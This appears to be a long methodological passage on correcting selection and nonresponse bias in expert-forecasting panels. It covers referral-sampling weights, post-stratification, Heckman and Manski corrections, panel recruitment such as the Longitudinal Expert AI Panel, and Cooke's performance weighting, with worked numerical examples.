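sum of (y/d) = 20 × 15/40 + 10 × 17/20 = 7.5 + 8.5 = 16

The estimate is 16, the field's average. Each group contributes 0.5 to the first sum, so the formula also recovers the modellers' true share of one half. Only the ratio between the counts matters, so the result would be the same if everyone reported half as many colleagues as they have.

The seeds still influence the estimate after weighting. In the panel of 22 modellers and 8 experimentalists, the weights reduce the modellers' share from 73% to 58%. Volz and Heckathorn advise leaving out the seeds because the researcher chose them, and doing so lowers the share to 56%. The estimate is then too low by a factor of about 1.3, a large improvement on a factor of three.

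Salganik and Heckathorn use a different formula, which copes better with unrepresentative seeds. If acquaintance is mutual, the modellers' links to experimentalists and the experimentalists' links to modellers are the same links, so counting them from either side must give the same total. It follows that

modellers' share = (20 × 0.4) ÷ (40 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4) = 0.5

where 20 and 40 are the numbers of colleagues, and 0.4 and 0.2 are the rates at which each group names the other. The number of modellers on the panel doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't matter that both seeds were modellers.

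However, the naming rates come from very few referrals. In the panel of 30, experimentalists would name only about six participants, two or three of them modellers. If by chance only one were a modeller, the formula would put the modellers' share of the field at 29%, and if four were, at 62.5%.

Salganik and Heckathorn applied their formula to jazz musicians in San Francisco. In the referral sample, 9.2% of musicians performed only solo, but the corrected estimate was 21.0%. Musicians who play alone know fewer others, so referrals tend to miss them. The correction also lowered the share whose work had been played on the radio from 48.7% to 31.4%. In a random sample of musicians' union members, that share was 81.6%, so a membership list can be further off than a chain of referrals. Nobody knows the true figures, so the study shows how much the correction can change an estimate, but not how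 accurate the corrected estimate is.

### What an expert interview project breaks

Volz and Heckathorn's main assumptions are that acquaintance is mutual, that the referral chain runs for enough waves that the sample no longer depends on who started it, that people make referrals at random from among those they know, and that they accurately report how many people they know. A typical expert interview project violates all four to some extent.

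Random choice is probably the least realistic assumption. An expert asked "who else should I talk to?" will name someone knowledgeable, articulate or like-minded. Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data*, say that random recruitment is often unrealistic. They describe models with a preference ratio, which is how much more likely a person is to name one kind of acquaintance than another.

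Suppose everyone in the invented field, including experimentalists, is twice as likely to name any given modeller they know as any given experimentalist, perhaps because the interviewer's question is about FLOPs. Modellers then settle at 84% of the chain. Weighting by the number of colleagues reduces their share only to 72%, and the estimate remains about 2.8 times too low.

Volz and Heckathorn reply that a preference does no harm if it is unrelated to both the answer and the number of people someone knows, which is true. They add that a preference for one group would produce many more referrals into that group than out of it, which researchers rarely see. But a single chain can't show such an imbalance. Once it has moved from an experimentalist to a modeller, it has to move back before it can make the same crossing again, so the numbers of referrals in the two directions differ by at most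 one, however strong the preference is.

A better test is to ask each expert how many modellers and how many experimentalists they know, and compare those numbers with the names they gave. The models that Reinoso and colleagues describe estimate the preference in this way and adjust the weights for it. In the example, the adjusted weights recover the true share of one half. Reinoso and colleagues extend the method from one characteristic at a time to several. The method still can't correct for a preference that nobody recorded, such as a habit of naming people who share one's own estimate, and an expert may not know what most colleagues would answer.

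The interviewer could avoid the problem by asking each expert to list every colleague who works on the question, then choosing names from the list at random. Salganik and Heckathorn reject this method for drug injectors, who may not want to identify their friends and whose friends are hard to find. Neuroscientists are easy to find, and few would mind listing their colleagues. The list also gives a more reliable count of colleagues than a guess would.

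The assumption that acquaintance is mutual fails for famous people. Suppose an eminent neuroscientist knows 40 colleagues, but 200 people would name her. Her weight should be 1/200, but the formula gives her 1/40, which is five times too much. Asking her won't help, because she can't know how many strangers would recommend her. *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025) extends the theory to networks in which some ties run only one way, and it calls the unknown chances of selection an essential drawback of the method.

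Reported numbers of colleagues are also rough. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 53 samples with 36,547 participants and found that the numbers were imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts. Errors in small numbers can matter even more, because an expert who reports knowing two colleagues gets a weight of 1/2, as much as all 20 modellers in the earlier example combined. The interviewer should therefore define "colleague" carefully and check how much the result depends on the few people who report the smallest numbers.

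Interview projects also tend to stop after a wave or two. In the simulations in *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009), unrepresentative seeds caused far more bias when homophily was strong. Salganik and Heckathorn recommend handing out few coupons so that the sample goes through many waves before reaching its target size. If a project starts with two seeds and every interviewee names two new people, it reaches 30 interviews after three waves. If everyone names only one person, it takes 14 waves, and the project needs a substitute whenever someone declines.

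No weighting by acquaintance corrects for refusals, since people who turn down the interview are missing from every wave.

### How much precision is lost

Even when every assumption holds, a referral sample is less precise than a random one of the same size. *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) measured the loss by simulating the method on 85 real social networks whose members' characteristics were known. One network consisted of people in Colorado Springs at high risk of HIV, mainly sex workers, drug injectors and their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. Each simulated sample started from ten seeds, each participant recruited up to three others at random, and recruitment stopped at 500 participants. The simulation was run 10,000 times on each network.

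The estimates were almost exactly right on average but varied widely from sample to sample. Goel and Salganik report this variation as a *design effect*, the variance of the estimate divided by the variance it would have with a random sample of the same size. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

| | Colorado Springs | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Median design effect | 11.0 | 5.9 |
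| Random sample as precise as 500 referred people | 45 | 85 |
| Share of "95%" intervals that contained the true value (median) | 52% | 62% |

In Colorado Springs, the design effect ranged from 5.7 to 58.3, depending on the characteristic. Researchers planning such studies had usually assumed a design effect below 1.5. The standard intervals there were so narrow that about half missed the true value. Goel and Salganik doubt that the method does better in the field, where people don't recruit at random and some refuse.

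They also found that the weights often made little difference. In the schools, the typical error was 2.6 percentage points with weights and 2.5 without. In Colorado Springs, it was 3.4 with weights and 4.1 without. Weights help only when the number of contacts is related to the answer, and for most characteristics the two were hardly related. Nesterko and Blitzstein (2012), in *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling*, likewise found that the plain average did better in many simulations where the assumptions behind the weights failed. In the invented field, the number of contacts is very strongly related to the answer, so weighting is worthwhile. A researcher with real interviews can compare the answers of well-connected and poorly connected experts before deciding whether to use weights.

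A panel of 30 experts is much smaller than a sample of 500, so the design effects in the table don't carry over directly. Rohe gives a formula that depends on the shape of the referral tree and on λ, which measures how strongly the network divides into clusters. With two groups, λ is the sum of the rates at which each group names its own members, minus one. In the invented field, it is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

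If two seeds are drawn with probability proportional to how many colleagues they know, and each expert names two others for three waves, the formula gives a design effect of about 2.4 for the share of modellers. The resulting panel of 30 gives about the same precision as 12 experts chosen at random. With naming rates of 95% and 90%, λ is 0.85, the design effect is about 9, and the panel is equivalent to about three randomly chosen experts.

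Rohe also found that if each person names m others on average, the design effect keeps growing with the size of the sample whenever m × λ² is greater than 1. With two names each, this threshold is a λ of about 0.71. Above the threshold, each new expert adds little information because the people in a cluster mostly name one another. With two names each and a λ of 0.85, halving the error of a large referral sample would take about 19 times as many people, compared with four times as many for a random sample.

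Neuroscientists may cluster not only by method but also by characteristics the researcher never recorded, such as country or the laboratory where they trained. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) shows that a common formula underestimates the variance whenever people also cluster on an unobserved characteristic related to the answer. A narrow interval from a referral chain therefore deserves some suspicion, even if the chain moved freely between modellers and experimentalists.

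### What to record

*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology for respondent-driven sampling studies* (White, Hakim and colleagues, 2015) sets out reporting standards for studies that use referral samples. A later study, *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling of Belgian Men*, says it is still unclear how often the method's conditions hold, because many studies don't report the necessary information. An interviewer can keep referral records in a spreadsheet with one row for each name mentioned.

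| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Who named whom, including names the interviewer did not follow up | Shows how often each group names the other, and whether the interviewer favoured some names |
| How many colleagues of each kind the person knows | Supplies the weights and reveals preferences |
| Whether the person knows whoever named them | Tests whether acquaintance is mutual |
| The wave in which the name first came up | Shows whether answers are still drifting away from the seeds' |
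| Refusals and unanswered invitations | Allows a comparison between those who took part and those who did not |
| Names that had already come up | Shows when new names stop appearing |

If the average answer is 15.2 in the first wave and 15.8 in the third, the chain hasn't settled, and stopping there would give the seeds too much influence. A steady average may mean that the chain has settled, or that it never left the cluster where it began.

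Interviewers often stop when they hear no new names, though they may have covered only a small circle within the field. If 30 experts each name two people, and everyone in a field of 2,000 is equally likely to be named, only about one of the 60 names will be a repeat, compared with about 15 in a circle of 100. Many early repeats therefore suggest that the chain is confined to a small group, or that a few famous people attract most of the recommendations. The record of who named whom helps distinguish these cases, since in the second the repeats are all the same few names.

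An interviewer who suspects that the experts are naming only one another can start another chain from someone nobody has mentioned, preferably a critic of the approach most of the panel takes. If the two chains soon name the same people, they probably belong to one connected field, and the interviewer can analyse them together. If the chains never overlap, the referrals don't show how large each group is, and the interviewer needs an outside source, such as a membership list, to decide how much weight to give each group.

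## Correcting by weights, selection models and bounds

Weighting experts by the number of colleagues they know is useful only when experts are recruited through referral chains. The more general corrections all replace the missing answers with an assumption. A strong assumption gives a precise estimate that may be wrong, while a weak one gives a range that may be too wide to use.

### Weighting groups by their share of the field

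Post-stratification reweights a sample so that its groups have the shares they have in the target population:

estimate = sum of (group's share of the field × group's average in the sample)

In the invented field of 2,000 neuroscientists, the 24 modellers on the panel averaged 15 and the six experimentalists 17, so the panel's average was 15.4. Each group makes up half the field, so the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 17 = 16.0, which is the field's average.

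*Inverse-probability weighting* starts from each person's chance of taking part, p, and counts people more heavily the less likely they were to be on the panel:

estimate = sum of (y/p) ÷ sum of (1/p)

Here y is a person's answer. The field has 1,000 modellers and 1,000 experimentalists, so a modeller's chance of inclusion was 24 in 1,000 and an experimentalist's was 6 in 1,000. Their weights are about 42 and 167, and the estimate is again 16.0.

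The two methods give the same result when the researcher sorts people by a single characteristic. Inverse-probability weighting is more useful when several characteristics matter, because a logistic regression can estimate each person's chance of taking part from all of them. Steinert and Ruggeri's regressions for their survey on trials could supply these weights. The predicted participation rates were 13% for men and 7% for women, so a woman's answer would count for nearly twice as much as a man's.

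Both methods assume that, within each group, participants and non-participants hold the same views on average. Suppose instead that participants in both groups average 0.3 below their group's mean, perhaps because people who think the brain needs little computing power are keener to discuss it. The modellers on the panel then average 14.7 and the experimentalists 16.7. The raw average is 15.1 and the reweighted average is 15.7. Reweighting removes the error of 0.6 from the mix of groups, but the estimate is still too low by 0.3, a factor of two.

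Weights can also make an estimate worse. If participants' answers were 0.5 above their group's mean, the raw average would be 15.9, only 0.1 too low, because the two errors would nearly cancel. Reweighting would remove only the error from the mix of groups, giving 16.5, which is 0.5 too high.

### A test against official records

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, compared weighted survey results with the truth. In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to answer questions about their work during the COVID-19 lockdown, most of them online. It randomly assigned each person in the online group a chance, from 0 to 10%, of receiving a prepaid card worth about $110 for completing the survey. About 47% completed it. The agency had employment and earnings records for everyone invited, including those who never replied.

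Participants who had been offered no payment earned 18% more than the population average before the lockdown. Reweighting by the characteristics of people's municipalities hardly changed the errors. Reweighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling changed them more, but often increased them. Among people offered the highest payments, the survey overstated the share who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before this reweighting and by 4.6 points after it. Dutz and colleagues also tried machine-learning methods, but substantial bias remained.

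Having a job may affect survey participation more than having an opinion about neurons does, so errors in expert panels may not be as large as these. But a researcher who reweights neuroscientists by country and seniority relies on the same kind of background facts, which may explain equally little about why some people answered.

Most researchers nonetheless use nothing beyond weights, if they correct for selection at all. Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based studies in five leading economics journals. Only 16% of the studies that had collected their own data reweighted the answers, and nearly half of all the studies didn't discuss non-response bias.

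Some newer weighting methods let the chance of taking part depend on the answer itself. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) applies such a method to a survey about mood, on the grounds that people in a good mood are more cooperative. The results differ substantially from those of methods that ignore this link. However, the researcher has to model how answers relate to participation without having the answers of people who did not take part.

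### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known model of this kind in the 1970s. It has one equation for taking part and another for the answer:

willingness = a + b × payment + u

answer = μ + e

A person takes part if their willingness is above zero. The term u covers everything apart from the payment that makes someone more or less willing, μ is the field's average, and e is how far a person's answer lies from it. The model allows u and e to be correlated and, in its standard form, assumes that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It follows that

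participants' average = μ + k × M

The correction factor M, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the response rate. It is the height of the standard normal curve at the point where the area to the left equals the response rate, divided by the response rate. M is 1.55 at a response rate of 15%, 0.88 at 45%, and zero when everyone answers. The other factor, k, is the correlation between u and e multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers. If willing people tend to give low answers, k is negative.

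One survey with one response rate gives a single equation with two unknowns. If 15% of those invited respond and their answers average 15.4, the field's average could be 15.4 with no selection bias, or 16.0 with a k of −0.39. Randomly assigned payments supply a second equation. Suppose that 15% of people offered $50 respond and average 15.40, while 45% of people offered $500 respond and average 15.66:

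15.40 = μ + 1.55k

15.66 = μ + 0.88k

Subtracting one from the other gives k = −0.39, and the field's average is then 16.0.

The payment has to change who takes part without changing what they say. Seniority could not replace it, because senior people may respond less often and also hold different views, and the model couldn't separate the two effects. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) states the same condition for a survey of professors. A random payment usually meets it, though an expert who receives $500 from a funder might lean towards the answer the funder seems to want. There is no record to check an opinion against, but the Norwegian agency could check whether the payment affected answers about applying for unemployment benefits. Those answers matched the records for 98% of participants, and the match hardly varied with the payment.

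### Random payments in a survey of professors

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used Heckman's model in a survey that asked professors at about 150 American universities how larger or longer grants would change their research. They emailed 131,672 people, and 4,388 (3.3%) completed the survey.

Each person was randomly offered no incentive, a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both the lottery and the vote. Each was also randomly assigned zero, one or two reminders. The completion rate was about 1.9% with no incentive and no reminders, and about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. Reminders had a much stronger effect than incentives.

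Myers and Tham used these differences, along with each professor's rank, institution and field, to estimate everyone's chance of completing the survey. They converted these chances into M and included it as a variable in all their regressions. They accept that sending everyone both incentives and two reminders would have produced a larger sample. But then they would have had no random variation to use for the correction.

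Even in the group with the highest completion rate, more than 95% of those invited didn't finish, so the model extrapolates far beyond the data. If the groups with completion rates of 1.9% and 4.5% gave different average answers, the equations above would multiply that difference by about seven to estimate the gap between the 1.9% group's average and the population's. A small chance difference between the groups could therefore produce a large false correction.

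### Why the model failed in Norway

In Norway, randomly assigned payments revealed selection bias. Without bias, people offered different payments should have given the same answers on average, but 7.5% of participants offered no payment had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the highest payments. The highest payments raised the completion rate from 45.7% to 51.6%, but they also made some errors larger, including the overestimate of earnings before the lockdown, which rose from 18% to 30%.

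In one study, the earnings gap between participants and non-participants nearly doubled, from about $1,050 to $1,920 a month, while the response rate rose by only six percentage points. J-PAL, a research network in development economics, changed its advice on response rates because of this study. The result also weakens the case for paying a small random sample of AI researchers more.

Heckman's model increased the bias instead of correcting it. Participants offered no payment earned an average of $3,666 a month before the lockdown, and those offered the highest payments earned about $4,030. At these response rates, the model's equations multiply the difference by about nine, which puts the population's average at nearly $7,000, compared with a true average of $3,096.

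Dutz and colleagues suggest that some non-participants saw the invitation and declined because the payment was too low, while others never saw it. Payments brought in people who had earned much more than the early participants, and reminders brought in people who had earned somewhat less. A model based only on payments treats all non-participants as more extreme versions of those who declined because of the payment.

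They then built a model with both kinds of non-participant. On the advice of the agency's survey staff, they assumed that 40% of people never saw an email. The model's range for average earnings before the lockdown was $4,171 to $4,376, which is far better than $7,000 but still at least 35% too high. The uncorrected average of unpaid participants was closer to the truth. For earnings after the lockdown, the model's range of $2,342 to $3,546 contained the true figure of $2,981.

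Expert surveys probably also have both kinds of non-participant. A neuroscientist who declines because she thinks the question is meaningless may hold quite different views from one whose spam filter caught the invitation. It is therefore risky to assume that people who still refuse $500 resemble those who accepted $500 after refusing $50.

Sometimes random changes to a survey hardly affect participation, which leaves a selection model with little information for correcting the bias. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examines a survey that randomly varied an advance postcard, the study's title, the position of the political questions, and whether people could see a prepaid reward. Together these changes had no clear association with response (p = 0.418). The paper instead uses callback data, which record repeated attempts to reach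 the same people.

Researchers who can't vary payments can use records of their reminders instead. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses*, show how to use each person's history of requests and responses in a standard selection correction. They find that randomly varying the total number of requests is unnecessary if responses don't depend on time and insufficient if they do. Most interviewers send reminders anyway, so recording the date of each one takes little extra work.

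### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed making no assumption about the missing people beyond the range of answers they could give. For a share, that range is 0 to 100%:

lowest possible share = response rate × respondents' share

highest possible share = response rate × respondents' share + (1 − response rate)

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 15% of those reached responded, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The share among everyone reached could be anywhere from about 6% (0.15 × 0.38), if no nonrespondents would have given that answer, to about 91% (0.06 + 0.85), if all of them would have.

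The distance between the bounds equals the non-response rate, whatever the sample size. If the team had invited twice as many researchers and the same share had answered, the bounds would still have been 85 points apart. Manski obtained much tighter bounds for American employment from a survey in which only about 5% of people failed to answer the question.

Randomly assigning people to different payments can narrow the bounds. Each payment group gives its own bounds, and since the groups are random samples of the same population, the true share must lie within all of them, apart from chance error. The table gives the results for the share of Norwegian adults who had a job before the lockdown.

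| Method | Estimated share with a job |
|---|---|
| Average of participants offered no payment | 63% |
| Average of participants offered the highest payments | About 68% |
| Heckman's model | 83% |
| Manski's bounds | 30–83% |
| Manski's bounds, using the random payments | 34–83% |
| Official records | 57% |

Only the bounds contain the true figure, but they are too wide to be much use to an official trying to measure the lockdown's effect.

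An assumption about the direction of the bias narrows the bounds considerably. If we assume that AI researchers who didn't respond are no more worried than those who did, the upper bound falls from 91% to 38%. This fits the common suspicion that worried researchers were keener to answer, but the Norwegian data show that such assumptions can fail. People who took part only because of the payment were more likely to have had a job before the lockdown, so Dutz and colleagues tried assuming that non-participants were even more likely to have had one. The resulting bounds were much narrower, but they missed the true value for all six outcomes checked.

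Another option is to assume a limit on how much non-respondents differ from respondents. If the share among non-respondents is within 20 points of the respondents' 38%, the share across the whole list is between 21% and 55%. This range is only as credible as the assumed 20-point limit.

For a parameter such as computing power, bounding the average also requires limits on the answers. Suppose nobody in the invented field would answer below 10¹² or above 10²⁴. With 30 panellists out of 2,000 people, the field's average exponent could be anywhere from about 12.1 to 23.9, which is almost the whole range assumed before the interviews.

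The bounds are more informative if the researcher draws 40 names at random and persuades 30 of them to talk. If those 30 average 15.4, the average for all 40 lies between about 14.6 and 17.6. Bounding the median doesn't require limits on the answers. If the ten missing people would all have given very low answers, the median of the 40 would lie between the 10th and 11th lowest of the 30 recorded answers, and if they would all have given very high ones, between the 20th and 21st. Grace used the same reasoning for people who left her survey partway through. It works only when more than half of those invited respond, so it can't limit how far the 85% who never started could have moved the median. These ranges don't include the chance error from drawing only 40 names.

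### How different the missing experts would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from a conclusion and works out what would overturn it. For a share, the calculation is

non-respondents' share at the turning point = (threshold − response rate × respondents' share) ÷ (1 − response rate)

Of the AI researchers who responded, 38% see a 10% chance or more of an extinction-level outcome. At least a quarter of all the researchers on the list hold that view unless the share among non-respondents is below about 23%, which is (0.25 − 0.057) ÷ 0.85. At least one in ten hold it unless that share is below about 5%.

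Differences between known groups can help us judge whether a gap of 15 points is plausible. On the similar question about a 5% chance, respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field were ten points below respondents as a whole. The gap between respondents and non-respondents would have to be 1.5 times as large to overturn the first claim, which is possible but not the most likely outcome. The 33-point gap needed to overturn the second claim is hard to believe.

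Nonresponse bias can differ from one question to the next within a single survey. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs and colleagues (2026) estimated the correlation between people's willingness to respond and their answers to questions about Americans' political attitudes. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.5, and the correction was substantial for a few questions and negligible for most. A team that finds little bias in forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone should therefore check its questions about risk separately.

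For a small panel, the researcher can vary two unknowns together and report the result for each combination. The table does this for the invented panel on which modellers averaged 14.7 and experimentalists 16.7. The columns show how far each group's average, including people who weren't interviewed, lies above the average of those who were. The numbers are exponents.

| Modellers' share of the field | No difference | 0.3 higher | 0.6 higher | 1.0 higher |
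|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| 50% | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| 70% | 15.3 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

Suppose the forecast depends on whether the field's average is below 10¹⁷, which it is in 11 of the 12 cells. If the field is evenly divided, the rest of the field would have to raise each group's average by 1.3, a factor of 20, to change the conclusion. Answers within each group have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so this would take a very unusual panel. But if the forecast depends on whether the average is below 10¹⁶, the answer is unclear from the table, and the researcher should say so.

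Below the table, the researcher should explain where the range of shares came from and why the largest difference is 1.0 and not 0.5 or 2. The project's own data may provide some evidence. If experts who replied only after a third reminder answered 0.4 higher than those who replied at once, a table that stops at 0.3 understates the possible bias. Ideally, the researcher chooses the range before looking at the results, because anyone who has seen them can always find a range narrow enough to protect a favourite conclusion.

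### What 30 interviews can support

With 30 interviews, post-stratification by one characteristic is possible, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few people. The six experimentalists on the panel count for half of the reweighted average. If one of them answered 10²⁰ instead of 10¹⁷, the plain average would rise by 0.1 and the reweighted average by 0.25. Weighting by several characteristics quickly becomes impossible. Two research methods, four regions and two levels of seniority make 16 groups, so most groups would contain one or two people and some would be empty.

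Heckman's model needs far more answers. Suppose the researcher interviews 15 people who were offered $50 and 15 who were offered $500. Even with response rates as different as 15% and 45%, the corrected average would have a margin of error of about two orders of magnitude either way. If the researcher invited the whole field of 2,000, half at each payment, about 600 people would answer and the margin would fall to about 0.45 orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly three. The payments would total over $230,000. A smaller difference in response rates would require thousands of answers, which many specialist fields can't provide.

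Even testing for bias with random payments also takes a large sample. One earlier economics study varied its payments at random and found little sign of selection. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, for all but one variable, the study had too few participants to detect a difference large enough to matter.

A researcher with 30 interviews should therefore reweight by the one characteristic most closely related to the answer and publish a grid like the one above. Bounds are worth adding if the researcher drew names at random and most of those people agreed to talk. Researchers with thousands of survey responses can also use inverse-probability weights based on several characteristics and, if they randomised payments or reminders, a selection model.

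Clear examples of these corrections in expert forecasting are hard to find. Myers and Tham come close, since the professors they surveyed also estimated how much research money they would raise over the next five years. But each professor predicted their own funding, whereas the members of a forecasting panel all estimate the same quantity.

Grace and colleagues looked for bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents, but their main forecast for human-level AI is an unweighted average of the respondents' forecasts. They published their anonymised data, so other researchers could try weights or bounds. Their pilot also offered payment to a randomly chosen group, which provides the random variation that a selection model needs. Within days, however, the team extended the offer to the unpaid group, so only the earliest replies can be used to compare people who had been offered money with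 people who hadn't.

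## Choosing the panel and weighting experts by accuracy

Researchers use weights, selection models and bounds to try to correct an average after the interviews. They can also decide beforehand who should be on the panel, or give more weight to experts who have answered similar questions accurately.

### Quotas and nominated opponents

A quota fixes how many people from each group the researcher will interview. In the invented field of neuroscientists, the researcher could interview 15 modellers and 15 experimentalists. The typical chance error in the average exponent would then be 0.20, compared with 0.26 after reweighting the panel of 24 modellers and six experimentalists. With that lopsided mix, the researcher would need about 47 interviews to match the precision of the quota panel. Quotas don't remove the bias that comes from who agrees to talk within each group.

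Quotas for opposing schools of thought can distort the average. Suppose nine tenths of a field think the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and one tenth think it needs 10²¹. The field's average exponent is 15.6, but a panel with equal numbers from each school has an average exponent of 18, so the researcher's choice of quotas overstates the field's opinion by a factor of about 250. Equal quotas are still useful for hearing both sides, provided the researcher reports the schools separately or weights each by its share of the field.

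A mixed panel sometimes adds less variety than its make-up suggests. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* describes a Belgian pollution project with a panel of five environmental and health scientists, seven policy experts and seven social scientists. Each expert assessed the sites only from their own field's perspective, so no question drew on all 19.

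When groups on a panel differ in more than one way, it can also be hard to tell which difference explains their forecasts. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The experts were highly concerned and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether the groups differed because of their views on risk, their forecasting skill or their training. Adding sceptical experts and concerned superforecasters would help to separate these explanations.

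When researchers recruit by referral, they can ask each expert to name someone who disagrees with them. Suppose everyone in the invented field names one person in answer to the usual question and one opponent, who always belongs to the other camp. If m is the share of modellers in one wave, then on average

share in the next wave = ½ × [0.8 × m + 0.4 × (1 − m)] + ½ × (1 − m) = 0.7 − 0.3 × m

A chain that starts with two modellers and reaches 30 people then includes about 17 modellers, compared with 22 with the usual question alone. The estimate is too low by a factor of 1.3 instead of nearly three.

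This question brings in opponents, but it doesn't show how common they are in the field. If 90% of the field were modellers and the usual question picked colleagues at random, the chain of nominations would settle at 63% modellers. An expert may also name a friendly rival who disagrees only about details.

Drawing experts from several lists reaches people a single list would miss, but some people will be on more than one list. If a researcher randomly invites 10% of each of two lists, someone on both has a 19% chance of being invited, so their answer should get about half the weight of an answer from someone on only one.

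### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found its members

The Forecasting Research Institute combined most of these methods for its panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, a narrower group than everyone who publishes on AI.

The team built separate lists for four groups. The computer scientists were highly cited authors, chosen within age groups, and people who had written top-rated conference papers. The economists included highly cited authors on AI and technology and members of an existing panel of American economists. The industry list consisted of technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million and people who had contributed to leading models. For policy, the team randomly chose up to five researchers from each of 62 think tanks or groups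 within them. It also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

The team later expanded the lists to get enough participants. For example, it invited up to 20 more people at each think tank where 10% or fewer had responded. Inviting more people increases the number of answers, but the new participants are still people willing to respond. The breakdown by group covers 280 participants.

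| Group | Initial list | Expanded list | Participants | Participants as a share of the expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. By current work, they were 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. Sixty of the 67 superforecasters invited also took part, as did 1,400 members of the public.

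Experts could also use the form to recommend two people they expected to largely agree with and two they expected to largely disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. The team required those recommended to meet the standard of another list or have enough citations, but this excluded only seven of the people who enrolled.

Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to improving the world, compared with 14% of the people they had invited. People with such ties were therefore roughly 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as other invitees.

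The team then reweighted the experts by these two characteristics and by experience, age, gender, continent and education. It used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the initial list on one characteristic at a time, repeating until all the characteristics roughly match. The results barely changed, which suggests that the imbalance in effective altruists didn't distort them much. But if experts' opinions affected whether they responded, the weights can't correct for that within these groups.

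Each of the four professions gets a quarter of the total weight, though industry made up 36% of the initial invitees and policy 16%, so the panel's average doesn't represent any actual population. This matters little for most of its forecasts because the professions give similar answers. But about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between individuals, so the important divisions must lie mostly within professions, and quotas by profession do little to guarantee a balance between schools of thought.

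Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their lists may hold different views and that the weights may miss relevant differences. They also warn about experts leaving the panel. The number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by 4%, even though the institute pays $2,000 for a full year of surveys. Giving all experts the same background information saves time but makes their errors less independent.

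### Cooke's two scores

The panel's designers tried to find the right people to ask. In Roger Cooke's classical model, analysts instead test the people on a panel with seed questions, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn, and give more weight to those who do well. For each seed question, experts usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50%, and 95% chance of falling below.

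The first score, *calibration* or *statistical accuracy*, measures whether the truth falls in each part of an expert's range as often as it should. In ten questions, an accurate expert should expect half a true value below the low value, 4.5 on each side of the middle, and half a true value above the high value. The mismatch is

2 × number of questions × sum of s × ln(s/p)

Here s is the share of true values in each band and p is the share expected there. The score is the probability that a perfectly accurate expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

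The second score, *informativeness*, rewards narrow ranges. It uses the same kind of sum:

informativeness = sum of p × ln(p/r)

Here r is each band's share of a wider range that covers all the experts' answers and the truth. Without this score, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions about quantities measured in orders of magnitude, and the wider range for each question spans ten orders of magnitude. Expert A's interval from low to high value spans four orders of magnitude and expert B's spans one, and both intervals are centred in the wider range.

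| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low and middle values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and high values | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Informativeness | | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product of the two scores | | 0.38 | 0.025 |

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product, so A gets about 15 times as much weight as B. B's answers are three times as informative, but half of the true values fell outside B's intervals, which lowers B's weight far more than the narrow ranges raise it. The analyst sets an accuracy cut-off at the level that gives the combined forecast the best score, and B may fall below it and get no weight.

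### Testing the weights on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts and answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study when analysts scored both on the same questions used to set the performance weights. This comparison is biased towards performance weights because a method usually does well on the data it was fitted to.

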